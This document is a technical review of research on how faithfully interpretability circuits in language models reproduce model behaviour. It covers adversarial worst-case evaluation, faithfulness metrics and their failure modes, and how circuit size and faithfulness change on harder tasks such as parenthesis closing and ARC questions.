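*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the prompts on which the published IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits do worst. For each task, it pairs each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gives a million pairs. It then runs each circuit with resample ablation and measures the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the circuit's.

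Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso mixed the prompts more freely than earlier researchers had. In the original IOI data, a clean prompt and its corrupted partner share a place and object and differ only in the names. In the mixed pairs, a sentence about a necklace in a restaurant could have a partner about a drink in a garden. They also ran the test with the original, stricter pairing, and the table shows both sets of results.

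| Task | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Suppose the model is certain of one token. A divergence of 0.59 then means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 55%. A divergence of 5.15 means a probability of 0.6%, and 8.83 means less than 0.02%.

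The mixed pairing accounts for most of the high averages. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that replacing the place and the object should do no harm, because no head depends on them in Wang and colleagues' explanation of the IOI circuit. But that explanation covers how the model chooses between two names, while the KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary. In eight of the ten worst mixed IOI pairs, the circuit's top token was "them". This is a natural ending for a corrupted sentence such as "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", so the signals from outside the circuit seem to have determined the output.

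Even with the original pairing, which is the fairer test of the published claims, the IOI circuit had some severe failures. In one of the worst cases, Stephen and Jacob are at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to somebody. GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The circuit is supposed to explain how the model avoids repeating the giver's name, but it repeated that name in each of the ten worst cases listed for this pairing. These failures are rare. Only 1% of pairs had a divergence above 2.49, and one in 10,000 had a divergence above 5.34.

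In the mixed test, the IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The pattern appeared when the researchers grouped all million pairs by object. Under the original pairing, seven of the ten worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, whereas two or three would be expected by chance because the dataset has only eight objects. The ten worst mixed pairs alone are weak evidence of the pattern, because six involve one of these objects but four of those six use the same clean prompt. Other objects, such as a basketball, also caused large failures.

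For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs had the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" in all seven, although the clean function had no such parameter. These errors may be due more to one unusual corrupted prompt than to a class of clean prompts, and the researchers could not find a general reason why some docstring inputs did much worse than others. With the original pairing, the circuit usually chose a parameter that belonged to the function but was already described in the documentation.

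The greater-than circuit did much better. Its worst mixed pairs combined a late starting year, such as 1694, with a corrupted year ending in 01. Only five endings are correct after 94, while almost any is correct after 01, so the corrupted signals favour a very different set of answers. Even so, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

Under the original pairing, the circuit diverged most from the model on the prompt "The sanctions lasted from the year 1520 to 15". The model's top three endings were 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. All six are correct, but the circuit does not reproduce the model's tendency towards round numbers. A score that only counts correct answers would not show this difference.

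### How many prompts a worst-case check needs

The largest possible divergence is hard to estimate from a sample, because the next prompt could always be worse. A percentile is easier to bound. Let $x_p$ be the true value that a fraction $p$ of all divergences fall below. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso draw $n$ independent pairs, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the value at position $k = \lceil (p + \epsilon)n \rceil$ as an upper bound for $x_p$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin.

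This bound fails only if at least $k$ of the $n$ draws fall below $x_p$. Each draw does so with probability $p$, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The probability that the bound holds is therefore

$$P(\hat{x}_p \geq x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}(k - 1;\, n,\, p)$$

where $\hat{x}_p$ is the value at position $k$, and $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the probability of at most $k - 1$ such draws.

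For $p = 0.95$, a margin of 0.04 and a required confidence of 95%, their table lists a sample size of only 59. Here $k$ is also 59, so the bound is the largest divergence in the sample. It fails only if all 59 draws come from the lower 95% of the distribution, which has probability $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%.

A researcher who tests 59 independently drawn pairs and finds no divergence above 2 can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such pairs stay at or below 2. This holds for any distribution shape. It gives no information about the remaining 5% of pairs, where failures like "Jacob" would be, or about prompts that the dataset could never produce. A smaller margin gives a tighter bound but needs more data, and a margin of 0.01 takes 1,282 samples for the same confidence.

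The million mixed pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so they are not independent draws. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent draws, which they consider conservative. On that basis, there is about a 92% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound for the true 95th percentile.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

Rare prompts matter most when a researcher wants to explain them, such as those the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. They then measured how often circuits made the same choice as the model, separately for the prompts it got right and those it got wrong.

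With mean ablation, the published IOI circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.956. It agreed with the model on about 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the correct answer. Because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, overall agreement is still almost 99%.

Circuits from search algorithms had the same weakness. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all produced circuits that matched at least 97% of the model's correct choices, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. These searches did not explicitly reward correct answers, because they compared the circuit's output with the model's. The circuits may have matched fewer errors because the search data contained few of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search. Agreement on errors rose from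 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Another possible reason is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, when even a small difference between circuit and model can change the choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins. On IOI the gap remained for every circuit they tested. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it sometimes disappeared. A circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B was unreliable on close calls even when the model was right. It matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers overall, but only 46.7% of those with narrow margins, compared with 54.9% of the model's errors.

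For IOI, Zhang and colleagues also searched for attention heads at particular token positions that would reproduce more errors when added to the published circuit, and they selected 63 such additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors, so the improvement did not come just from making the circuit larger.

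Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what they would have taken from "snack", the extended circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of those prompts. Much of this effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which normally turn attention away from the repeated name.

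This supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the object affects the answer through parts of GPT-2 small outside the published circuit. It doesn't confirm their idea about romance, because Zhang and colleagues could not tell which property of the object mattered.

### How much an edge's effect varies

Search algorithms also average over prompts when they decide which edges belong in a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how well such an average describes single prompts. For each prompt and each edge in GPT-2 small, they replaced the signal on that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt and recorded the change in the success measure. This takes so much computation that they did it only for the IOI and greater-than tasks.

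The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half of its mean. For example, if an edge changes the logit difference by 0.2 on average, its effect on a typical prompt might differ from that by 0.1. When the effects were estimated with EAP instead of measured exactly, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Using more prompts makes the estimate of an edge's average effect more precise, but it doesn't make the average more representative of single prompts. If the effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, 100 independent prompts are enough to estimate the mean to within about 5%, but the effect still varies just as much from prompt to prompt.

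This variation can occur even if the model works the same way on every prompt. If an edge always supplies a quarter of the logit difference, its effect is 0.5 when the logit difference is 2 and 1.5 when it is 6. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences in mechanism, since Wu and colleagues found that the model uses different circuits for different templates, but the standard deviation alone is not enough to separate these from changes in the size of the logit difference.

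Méloux and colleagues also tested whether the variation changes which circuit a search returns. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. On IOI, the average overlap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small and 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B. When they generated fresh datasets instead, the overlap rose to 0.88 for GPT-2 small and 0.86 for Llama-3.2-1B. Drawing with repeats leaves out about a third of the original prompts, so some of the instability probably comes from having fewer distinct prompts.

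They tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8. This would be a demanding standard for small circuits. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, and would miss the threshold. In one comparison of search settings on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. These circuits also gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about how stable a faithful circuit would be.

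## Whether extreme single-prompt scores are real failures

Miller and colleagues took the wide range of single-prompt scores as a warning about the IOI circuit. Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts "largely benign" because they think the most extreme scores come from how researchers define the score, not from defects in the circuit.

### Dividing by a small change

Wu and colleagues treat a model's behaviour as a change between two prompts. One of their tasks is subject-verb agreement, where a clean prompt might be "The book on the table" and its corrupted partner "The books on the table". The success measure is the total probability of singular verbs minus the total probability of plural verbs. Let $Q_M$ be how much this measure rises in the full model between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, and let $Q_C$ be the same rise in the circuit. Faithfulness on the prompt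 is $Q_C / Q_M$. Wu and colleagues report its distance from 1, which they call unfaithfulness:

$$U = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q_M} \right| = \frac{|Q_M - Q_C|}{|Q_M|}$$

A perfect match scores 0. An empty circuit always scores 1, because its output does not change at all.

The circuit and the model give the same output on the corrupted prompt, so the numerator is the gap between their outputs on the clean prompt. A gap of 0.1 gives an unfaithfulness of 0.2 if the model's output changes by 0.5 between the two prompts, but 50 if it changes by only 0.002.

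Miller and colleagues divided by the model's logit difference on the clean prompt rather than by a change, but the arithmetic is similar. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 scores 20,000% if the model's logit difference is 0.015. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit on just under 1% of IOI prompts, so its logit difference falls on both sides of zero. A large dataset will therefore contain a few prompts where it is close enough to zero to produce outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

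A whole dataset can have the same problem. When Rai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one version of their task about objects in boxes, the empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model. The faithfulness formula divides by the difference between those two scores, which was so small that two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could differ by about 122 percentage points just because they used different samples of prompts.

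### A separate circuit for every prompt

Averaging may also explain the extreme scores. A search that averages edge scores over many prompts may return a circuit that suits some prompts better than others. To test this, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each prompt. They used CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG, which estimates how much each edge contributes to the model's change.

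The scores still varied greatly. Most prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]" had low unfaithfulness with circuits of about 826 edges in GPT-2 small, but one reached about 20. Averaging over prompts cannot have caused that score, because the search used only that prompt.

The same prompt, number 78 in the sample, shows how erratic a single-prompt score can be. Its unfaithfulness was 0.267 with only 31 edges but about 80 in a larger circuit. A value of 80 means that the gap between the circuit's result and the model's was 80 times the change in the model's own result between the clean and corrupted prompts. The success measure here is a difference between two probabilities, which lies between −1 and 1, so the gap can be at most 2 and the model's change at most about 0.025. GPT-2 small's output therefore barely changed when the prompt was corrupted, and there was almost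 no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce.

Wu and colleagues treat the good score at 31 edges as a coincidence. A circuit that computes something quite different from the model can still give the same output on one prompt. Adding edges may then bring the circuit closer to the model on most inputs but move it away on this one. To discount lucky matches, they define pessimistic unfaithfulness as the worst score at a given circuit size or any larger size they tested. By this measure, the 31-edge circuit also scores about 80.

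They conclude that researchers can still use the score to track how a circuit improves as it grows, but should not use it to decide which of two prompts has the better circuit.

However, the experiment does not fully rule out bad circuits. In *Query Circuits*, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez found that a prompt's own circuit could be unfaithful even when same-sized circuits found on variants of that prompt matched the model well. They blame noise in edge scores from a single prompt. The problem may be milder in the first experiment, which used CEAP instead of their method, EAP-IG. Even so, a poor score for a prompt's own circuit may mean that the search missed important edges.

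### Selective contribution scaling

A small denominator is only part of the explanation. If the gap shrank in proportion to the model's change, unfaithfulness would be the same on weak and strong prompts. Wu and colleagues found that it was usually worse on weak prompts, so the gap must shrink more slowly than the model's change does.

They attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling. When a model's behaviour is weaker, the contributions of the important edges shrink much more than those of the unimportant edges, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges accounts for a smaller share of the total contribution.

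In a made-up example, twelve edges add up to the model's change, and the circuit contains the two most important.

| | Strong prompt | Weak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 important edges | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Each of the 10 minor edges | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Model's change | 6 | 1.3 |
| Circuit's change | 5 | 0.5 |
| Circuit's share of the total | 83% | 38% |
| Gap | 1 | 0.8 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.17 | 0.62 |

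The gap is slightly smaller on the weak prompt, but unfaithfulness is more than three times as high.

Wu and colleagues support this account with a chain of rank correlations between prompts:

1. Weaker behaviour goes with a flatter distribution of edge scores. To measure flatness, they rank the edges by the absolute value of their scores and compute $\mu = \sum_{\ell} \ell \, u_\ell$, where $u_\ell$ is the share of the total that belongs to the edge at rank $\ell$. A higher $\mu$ means that more of the total lies with low-ranked edges. In the example, $\mu$ is 2.5 for the strong prompt and 5.2 for the weak one.
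2. A flatter distribution goes with a smaller share of the total inside a circuit of fixed size.
3. A smaller share goes with higher unfaithfulness.

They also found that prompts with weaker behaviour tended to have higher unfaithfulness but a smaller gap. This is their main evidence that a very poor score need not mean a large difference in output.

Wu and colleagues checked the correlations in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, for every template and a range of circuit sizes. The trends generally held, both for circuits found on single prompts and for circuits found by averaging within a template. Many of the correlations involving unfaithfulness were not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to templates where nearly all prompts had good scores. On greater-than, the gap first grew with the strength of the behaviour and then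 shrank, so they left out the top 30% of each template's range before computing that correlation. Circuits found by averaging also gave a few exceptions on greater-than, which Wu and colleagues think is because prompts within a greater-than template use circuits that are not very similar, so averaging works less well.

The evidence is broad for such small models, but it is correlational. Wu and colleagues did not change the contributions of particular edges to test whether doing so caused unfaithfulness.

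Their mechanism alone also cannot explain the largest scores. If all the edges contribute in the same direction, as in the table, a circuit with only a small share of the total produces a smaller change than the model, and its unfaithfulness cannot exceed 1. For a score of 20 or 80, the circuit's change must be larger than the model's or in the opposite direction, which can happen if contributions cancel. If each minor edge in the weak prompt contributed −0.049 instead of 0.08, the model's change would be only 0.01, but the circuit's would still be 0.5, and unfaithfulness would be 49. Ablation can also change what the edges inside the circuit do, as Geng and colleagues found.

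Whether such a case is benign depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. In this example, the model doesn't clearly favor either answer because opposing contributions nearly cancel. The circuit contains only the contributions on one side, so it clearly favors one answer. The gap of 0.49 might not matter for explaining how the model usually does the task, but it would matter a great deal for explaining why the model favored neither answer on this prompt.

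### A bounded score

Another way to handle extreme scores is to limit the effect any one of them can have. *Query Circuits* does this with Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), which adapts a measure from the MIB benchmark.

That measure is the circuit-model distance (CMD), with which Mueller and colleagues compare search methods. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges, then

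$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left| 1 - f(C_k) \right| dk$$

The best possible distance is 0. Mueller and colleagues approximate the integral by measuring circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joining the results with straight lines. If a method's circuits recovered nothing until they contained every edge, its distance would be about 0.75. Random circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.75, while the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03.

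Small circuits have little effect on this number, because half of the range lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 5% of the edges and everything from 10% onwards would still have a distance of about 0.07.

NDF takes the quantity inside the integral, applies it to one circuit on one prompt, caps it at 1 and turns it round so that 1 is best. In terms of the success measure $m$,

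$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left( \left| \frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \right|,\; 1 \right)$$

where $M$ is the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, which behaves like the model on the corrupted prompt. This is the same as $1 - \min(U, 1)$, so NDF and unfaithfulness contain the same information until unfaithfulness passes 1.

Wu and Barez work through three marketing questions from MMLU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their success measure here is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. For the first question, it was −0.04 for the model on the clean prompt, −0.16 on the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The ordinary faithfulness score is

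$$\frac{0.10 + 0.16}{-0.04 + 0.16} = \frac{0.26}{0.12} \approx 2.17$$

(Their table has 2.15, presumably from unrounded inputs.) The gap between model and circuit is 0.14. Dividing this by 0.12 gives 1.17, which the cap reduces to 1, so NDF is 0.

The four-prompt cancellation example has an average faithfulness score of 100%, but its average NDF is only 0.25 if the empty circuit's logit difference is 0. In that case, the errors of 4, 3, 2 and 3 are 100%, 75%, 50% and 75% of the model's logit difference, so the NDF values are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. High and low scores can't offset each other because NDF penalises errors in either direction before averaging.

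A cap also stops a few near-ties from dominating an average. On MMLU's astronomy questions, Wu and Barez found that the ordinary score fluctuated widely with circuit size, even when averaged over all 152 questions. NDF was a more stable measure of whether larger circuits were better.

But NDF keeps the same denominator as the ordinary score, so a trivial gap can still get the worst score on a prompt where the model's behaviour is weak. NDF also cannot distinguish trivial failures from serious ones. On another of the three questions, the model's measure was 0.96 and the circuit's was −0.13. The model was almost certain of the correct option, and the circuit no longer favoured it. NDF was 0 on this question too, although the gap was 1.09, compared with 0.14 on the earlier one.

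Average NDF scores also need their own baseline. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, random circuits scored between 0.1 and 0.2 rather than 0, because the gap on some questions happened to be smaller than the model's change. An average of 0.25 on those datasets would be only slightly better than chance.

### Failures that remain

The near-zero denominator is a convincing explanation for scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but a much less convincing one for the spread among ordinary prompts. The middle half of the IOI circuit's scores covered as much as 50 percentage points, even though GPT-2 small's logit difference is far from zero on most IOI prompts. The difference averages 3.56 and is positive on 99.3% of prompts. If it roughly follows a normal distribution, it is below 1 on only about 4% of prompts and above 2.6 on three-quarters of them.

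At the average logit difference, an error of 25 percentage points is a gap of about 0.9, which changes the odds between the two names by a factor of 2.4. Selective contribution scaling may account for some of this, since the correlations do not depend only on near-ties. However, Wu and colleagues searched for circuits on single prompts or within one template, and did not test the published IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues applied one hand-made circuit to many templates, so differences between templates could add to the spread.

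The worst scores tend to occur where the gap between the circuit and the model is small, which is reassuring, but the gap tends to be larger where the model has a strong preference. A circuit can have a respectable percentage on such a prompt and still differ from the model by more than it does on the prompts with terrible percentages. Rank correlations do not show whether these larger gaps are big enough to matter.

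An experiment in *Query Circuits* shows that scores can also be poor on prompts where the model has a strong preference. Wu and Barez selected 50 prompts, such as "The doctor said that", on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured the pronoun that fits a gender stereotype. They found a circuit for each prompt. NDF was above 0.8 on 27 prompts and lower on the other 23.

They then used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into more readable features, to find gender-related features in each circuit. Setting those features to zero reduced the bias by an average of 0.91 logits in the high-NDF group and 0.32 in the low-NDF group. The initial bias was similar in the two groups, at 3.4 and 3.1 logits. The low-scoring circuits in this experiment do seem to have been less useful for changing the model's behaviour. The slightly stronger initial bias in the high-NDF group does fit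 Wu and colleagues' account, and Wu and Barez also report that faithful circuits are easier to find where the model is more confident.

Other evidence of failure comes from KL divergence, which involves no division by the model's behaviour. When Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured it, some of the IOI circuit's worst results came from confidently repeating the giver's name when the model did not. Numerical problems can also inflate KL divergence. Wu and colleagues got infinite values for Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to zero. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a study of the reasoning that models write out before they answer, found that a KL-based measure became unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer. But these problems cannot explain why a circuit chooses the wrong name.

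The variation Miller and colleagues found in the docstring circuit's answer probabilities also doesn't involve a ratio. This is weaker evidence, because a circuit's probability for the right answer should vary if the model's own probability does.

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of averages to the average of ratios for scoring a whole dataset. Search algorithms already add up edge scores over all the prompts, so the ratio of averages matches their search criterion, and prompts with weak behaviour have little effect on it. But overshoots and undershoots can still cancel out, as they did in the four-prompt example.

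Researchers could keep the advantage and avoid the cancellation by adding up the absolute gaps before dividing:

$$\frac{\sum_i |Q_{M,i} - Q_{C,i}|}{\sum_i |Q_{M,i}|}$$

where $i$ runs over the prompts. The four-prompt example gives 12/16, or 0.75. Now add a fifth prompt on which the model's logit difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.52. Its unfaithfulness is 25, which would raise the average of the single-prompt values from 0.75 to 5.6. The pooled figure rises only to 0.78.

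Giving near-ties little weight is reasonable for describing how a model usually does a task, but it is a poor choice for explaining mistakes, because a small difference between the circuit and the model can reverse a close decision. On the first marketing question, the model gave the correct option slightly less probability than the average wrong one, while the circuit gave it more than the average wrong one. But close decisions don't fully explain why circuits miss a model's errors. When Zhang and colleagues matched errors with equally close correct answers on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, circuits with 5%, 10% and 20% of the edges in Gemma-2 2B still reproduced the correct answers 15 to 21 percentage points more often than the errors.

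## What happens to faithfulness as tasks get harder

A task can be hard because it takes many steps of calculation, involves many items to keep track of, uses natural questions instead of filled-in templates, or calls for an answer many tokens long. These don't always occur together. For example, adding two numbers takes more calculation than naming the person who received a drink, but the prompts can be just as uniform.

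A harder task can show up as lower faithfulness or as a larger circuit, depending on how researchers choose the circuit's size. Suppose that circuits with 1% of a model's edges score 0.95 on an easy task and 0.6 on a hard one, and that the hard task needs 8% of the edges to reach 0.95. A researcher who always keeps 1% of the edges will report that faithfulness fell, while one who adds edges until the score reaches 0.95 will report two equally faithful circuits, one eight times as large as the other. A circuit with every edge always scores 1, so a claim that faithfulness is low on a task only makes sense for a given circuit size.

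### Early failures on simple tasks

Low scores appeared before anyone had tried difficult tasks. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced *causal scrubbing*, a way of testing a detailed explanation of a model. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes the procedure. Researchers replace each activation that the explanation treats as unimportant with its value on any other input. They swap important activations only between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. They then check how much of the model's performance is left. The usual measure of performance is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the right answers a high probability.

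One of Redwood's test cases was a tiny transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The broad claims in the explanation recovered 88% to 93% of the loss. A version with more detailed claims recovered 72%, but its loss of 1.22 was worse than that of a constant guess. A model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced strings in the data, would have a loss of 0.57.

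This is possible because the score's zero point, the loss that counts as 0%, was so high. If the trained model's own loss was close to zero, a loss of 1.22 scores 72% only when the zero point is about 4.4. A very confident model has a loss that high when its outputs are unrelated to the right answers. The Redwood researchers still considered the explanation meaningful, because the scrubbed model stayed confident and so each mistake added a lot to its loss.

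Neel Nanda and colleagues also had limited success in the 2023 study behind the Sports Players circuit, where they found roughly where the model recalls the fact but could not explain how the neurons there look it up. Few people would call either task difficult, so a full explanation can fail even when a task isn't hard.

### More parentheses to close

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) made one task harder in small steps. Each prompt contains a comment and an unfinished line of Python, such as `print(str(str(245`, and the model has to close every open parenthesis. All seven models they tested have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so the answer is always one token long and only the number of parentheses to match increases.

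To find circuits, they replaced each attention head's output at each token position with its value from a corrupted prompt, which had an extra open parenthesis. They ranked these head-position pairs by how far the replacement moved the model's probabilities from the right token towards the wrong one. They kept the top-ranked pairs as a circuit, and counted the circuit as faithful if its average score reached 0.9. The table shows how many pairs the faithful circuits contained.

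| Model | One parenthesis | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 medium | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | – |
| GPT-2 large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 | 24 | 50 | – |
| CodeLlama-7B | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

The dashes are for tasks on which the model got almost nothing right, so there was no behaviour to explain.

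GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but the circuit's count reaches 1,264 because each head is counted separately at every token position. A prompt with three parentheses is about 13 tokens long for GPT-2, which gives 1,872 possible head-position pairs. By this rough count, the circuit keeps two-thirds of the pairs and the other very large circuits in the table keep between 60% and 75%, so they are no longer small subsets of the attention heads.

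Every circuit also includes all the MLP layers, because testing them would have taken too much computation. The circuit of "one" for GPT-2 small is therefore one head at one position plus all 12 MLP layers. EAP and similar shortcuts would have needed less computation, but in early trials they did not produce reasonably faithful circuits.

For most of the models, more parentheses eventually meant a much larger circuit. But CodeLlama's circuits shrank from 31 pairs to 5 as the task went from one parenthesis to three, and grew only at four. GPT-2 large needed 4,902 pairs for two parentheses, while GPT-2 small needed one, although both models got every two-parenthesis prompt right. So neither the number of parentheses alone nor the model's accuracy predicts the size of the circuit.

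Rai and colleagues' faithfulness score can be high even when the circuit prefers a wrong token. They divided the right token's logit by the largest logit of any token, and compared this ratio between the circuit, the full model and the corrupted run. Suppose the ratio is 90% in the corrupted run, 99% in the circuit and 100% in the full model. The circuit then scores 0.9, yet it prefers a wrong token. For some models and tasks, the researchers also found no corrupted prompts that made the wrong token more likely than the right one, so they relaxed this requirement. That could have distorted some of the circuit sizes, because the score divides by the gap between the full model and the corrupted run, which is small when the corrupted prompt barely changes the output.

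A large circuit does not mean that the task needs that many heads. It takes thousands of head-position pairs to reproduce what some of the models do by themselves, but boosting a few heads can push a model to the right answer. In another experiment, the researchers ranked heads by how reliably their direct effect on the output favoured the right token, then multiplied the outputs of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. GPT-2 XL had never closed three or four parentheses correctly, but boosting ten heads raised its accuracy to about 100% on both. In Pythia-6.9B, boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads did the same for four parentheses.

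In their 2026 work on data-driven circuit discovery, Rai and colleagues also increased the number of items in a prompt, this time from two to eight. They searched for a circuit at each length and tested it on prompts of all seven lengths. The table shows results for four of the seven circuits.

| Circuit found on | Tested on 2 items | Tested on 5 items | Tested on 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
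| 3 items | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 5 items | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 8 items | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

When each circuit was tested on prompts of the length it was found on, the scores were 0.00, 0.57, 0.79, 1.02, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.88, from shortest to longest. The circuit found on five-item prompts worked well at every length, including on two-item prompts, where the direct search had failed. So a faithful circuit for two-item prompts does exist, but the search on those prompts didn't find it.

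### From names to science questions

The MIB benchmark covers a wider range of tasks. In arithmetic, the model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits. In the multiple-choice task (MCQA), it reads a statement such as "A box is brown" and picks the box's colour from four options. The science questions in ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge use the same format. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for these tasks on a test set that the competing teams could not access.

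The table shows the circuit-model distance (CMD), where a perfect score is 0 and random circuits score about 0.7. "EAP-IG-inputs" is ordinary EAP-IG, which blends inputs, while "EAP-IG-activations" blends activations inside the model.

| Model | Search method | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
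| Llama-3.1 8B | EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2 2B | EAP | 0.06 | – | 0.08 | 0.04 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B | EAP-IG-inputs | 0.04 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| Gemma-2 2B | EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | – | 0.07 | 0.04 | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | EAP | 0.15 | – | 0.07 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | EAP-IG-inputs | 0.02 | – | 0.08 | – | – |
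| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | EAP-IG-activations | 0.01 | – | 0.05 | – | – |

Only Llama has a score for every task, partly because the benchmark focuses on models that get at least 75% of a task right. Its scores seem to decline clearly, from almost perfect on IOI to a distance of 0.18 or more on ARC-Challenge, but not in line with how much work each task requires. Arithmetic requires calculation, and its circuits are as good as those for IOI or slightly better. The distances for MCQA are around ten times as large, even though the task requires almost no work because the answer is in the prompt. The MCQA distances are also less certain, because the test has only 50 questions, compared with 1,000 for IOI.

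ARC-Easy differs from MCQA mainly in that the model has to know some science. That made little difference with EAP, and with EAP-IG-inputs the distance fell slightly. Only EAP-IG-activations did much worse. The best evidence that difficulty itself matters is that all three methods do worse on ARC-Challenge than on ARC-Easy, which has the same format but easier questions. However, ARC-Challenge has only half as many questions for the circuit search, and the comparison uses a single model.

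Gemma does not show the decline. Its circuits for ARC-Easy match the model about as closely as its circuits for IOI do, so a general property of science questions doesn't explain why Llama's ARC circuits are worse.

CMD also doesn't distinguish between circuits that need to be large and circuits that are inaccurate at many sizes. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 10% of the edges and everything with 20% would have a distance of about 0.15. If the same jump came between 20% and 50%, the distance would be about 0.35. Circuits whose faithfulness stayed a little below or above 1 at every size could produce the same distances. Llama's 0.22 on ARC-Challenge may therefore reflect either problem, or both.

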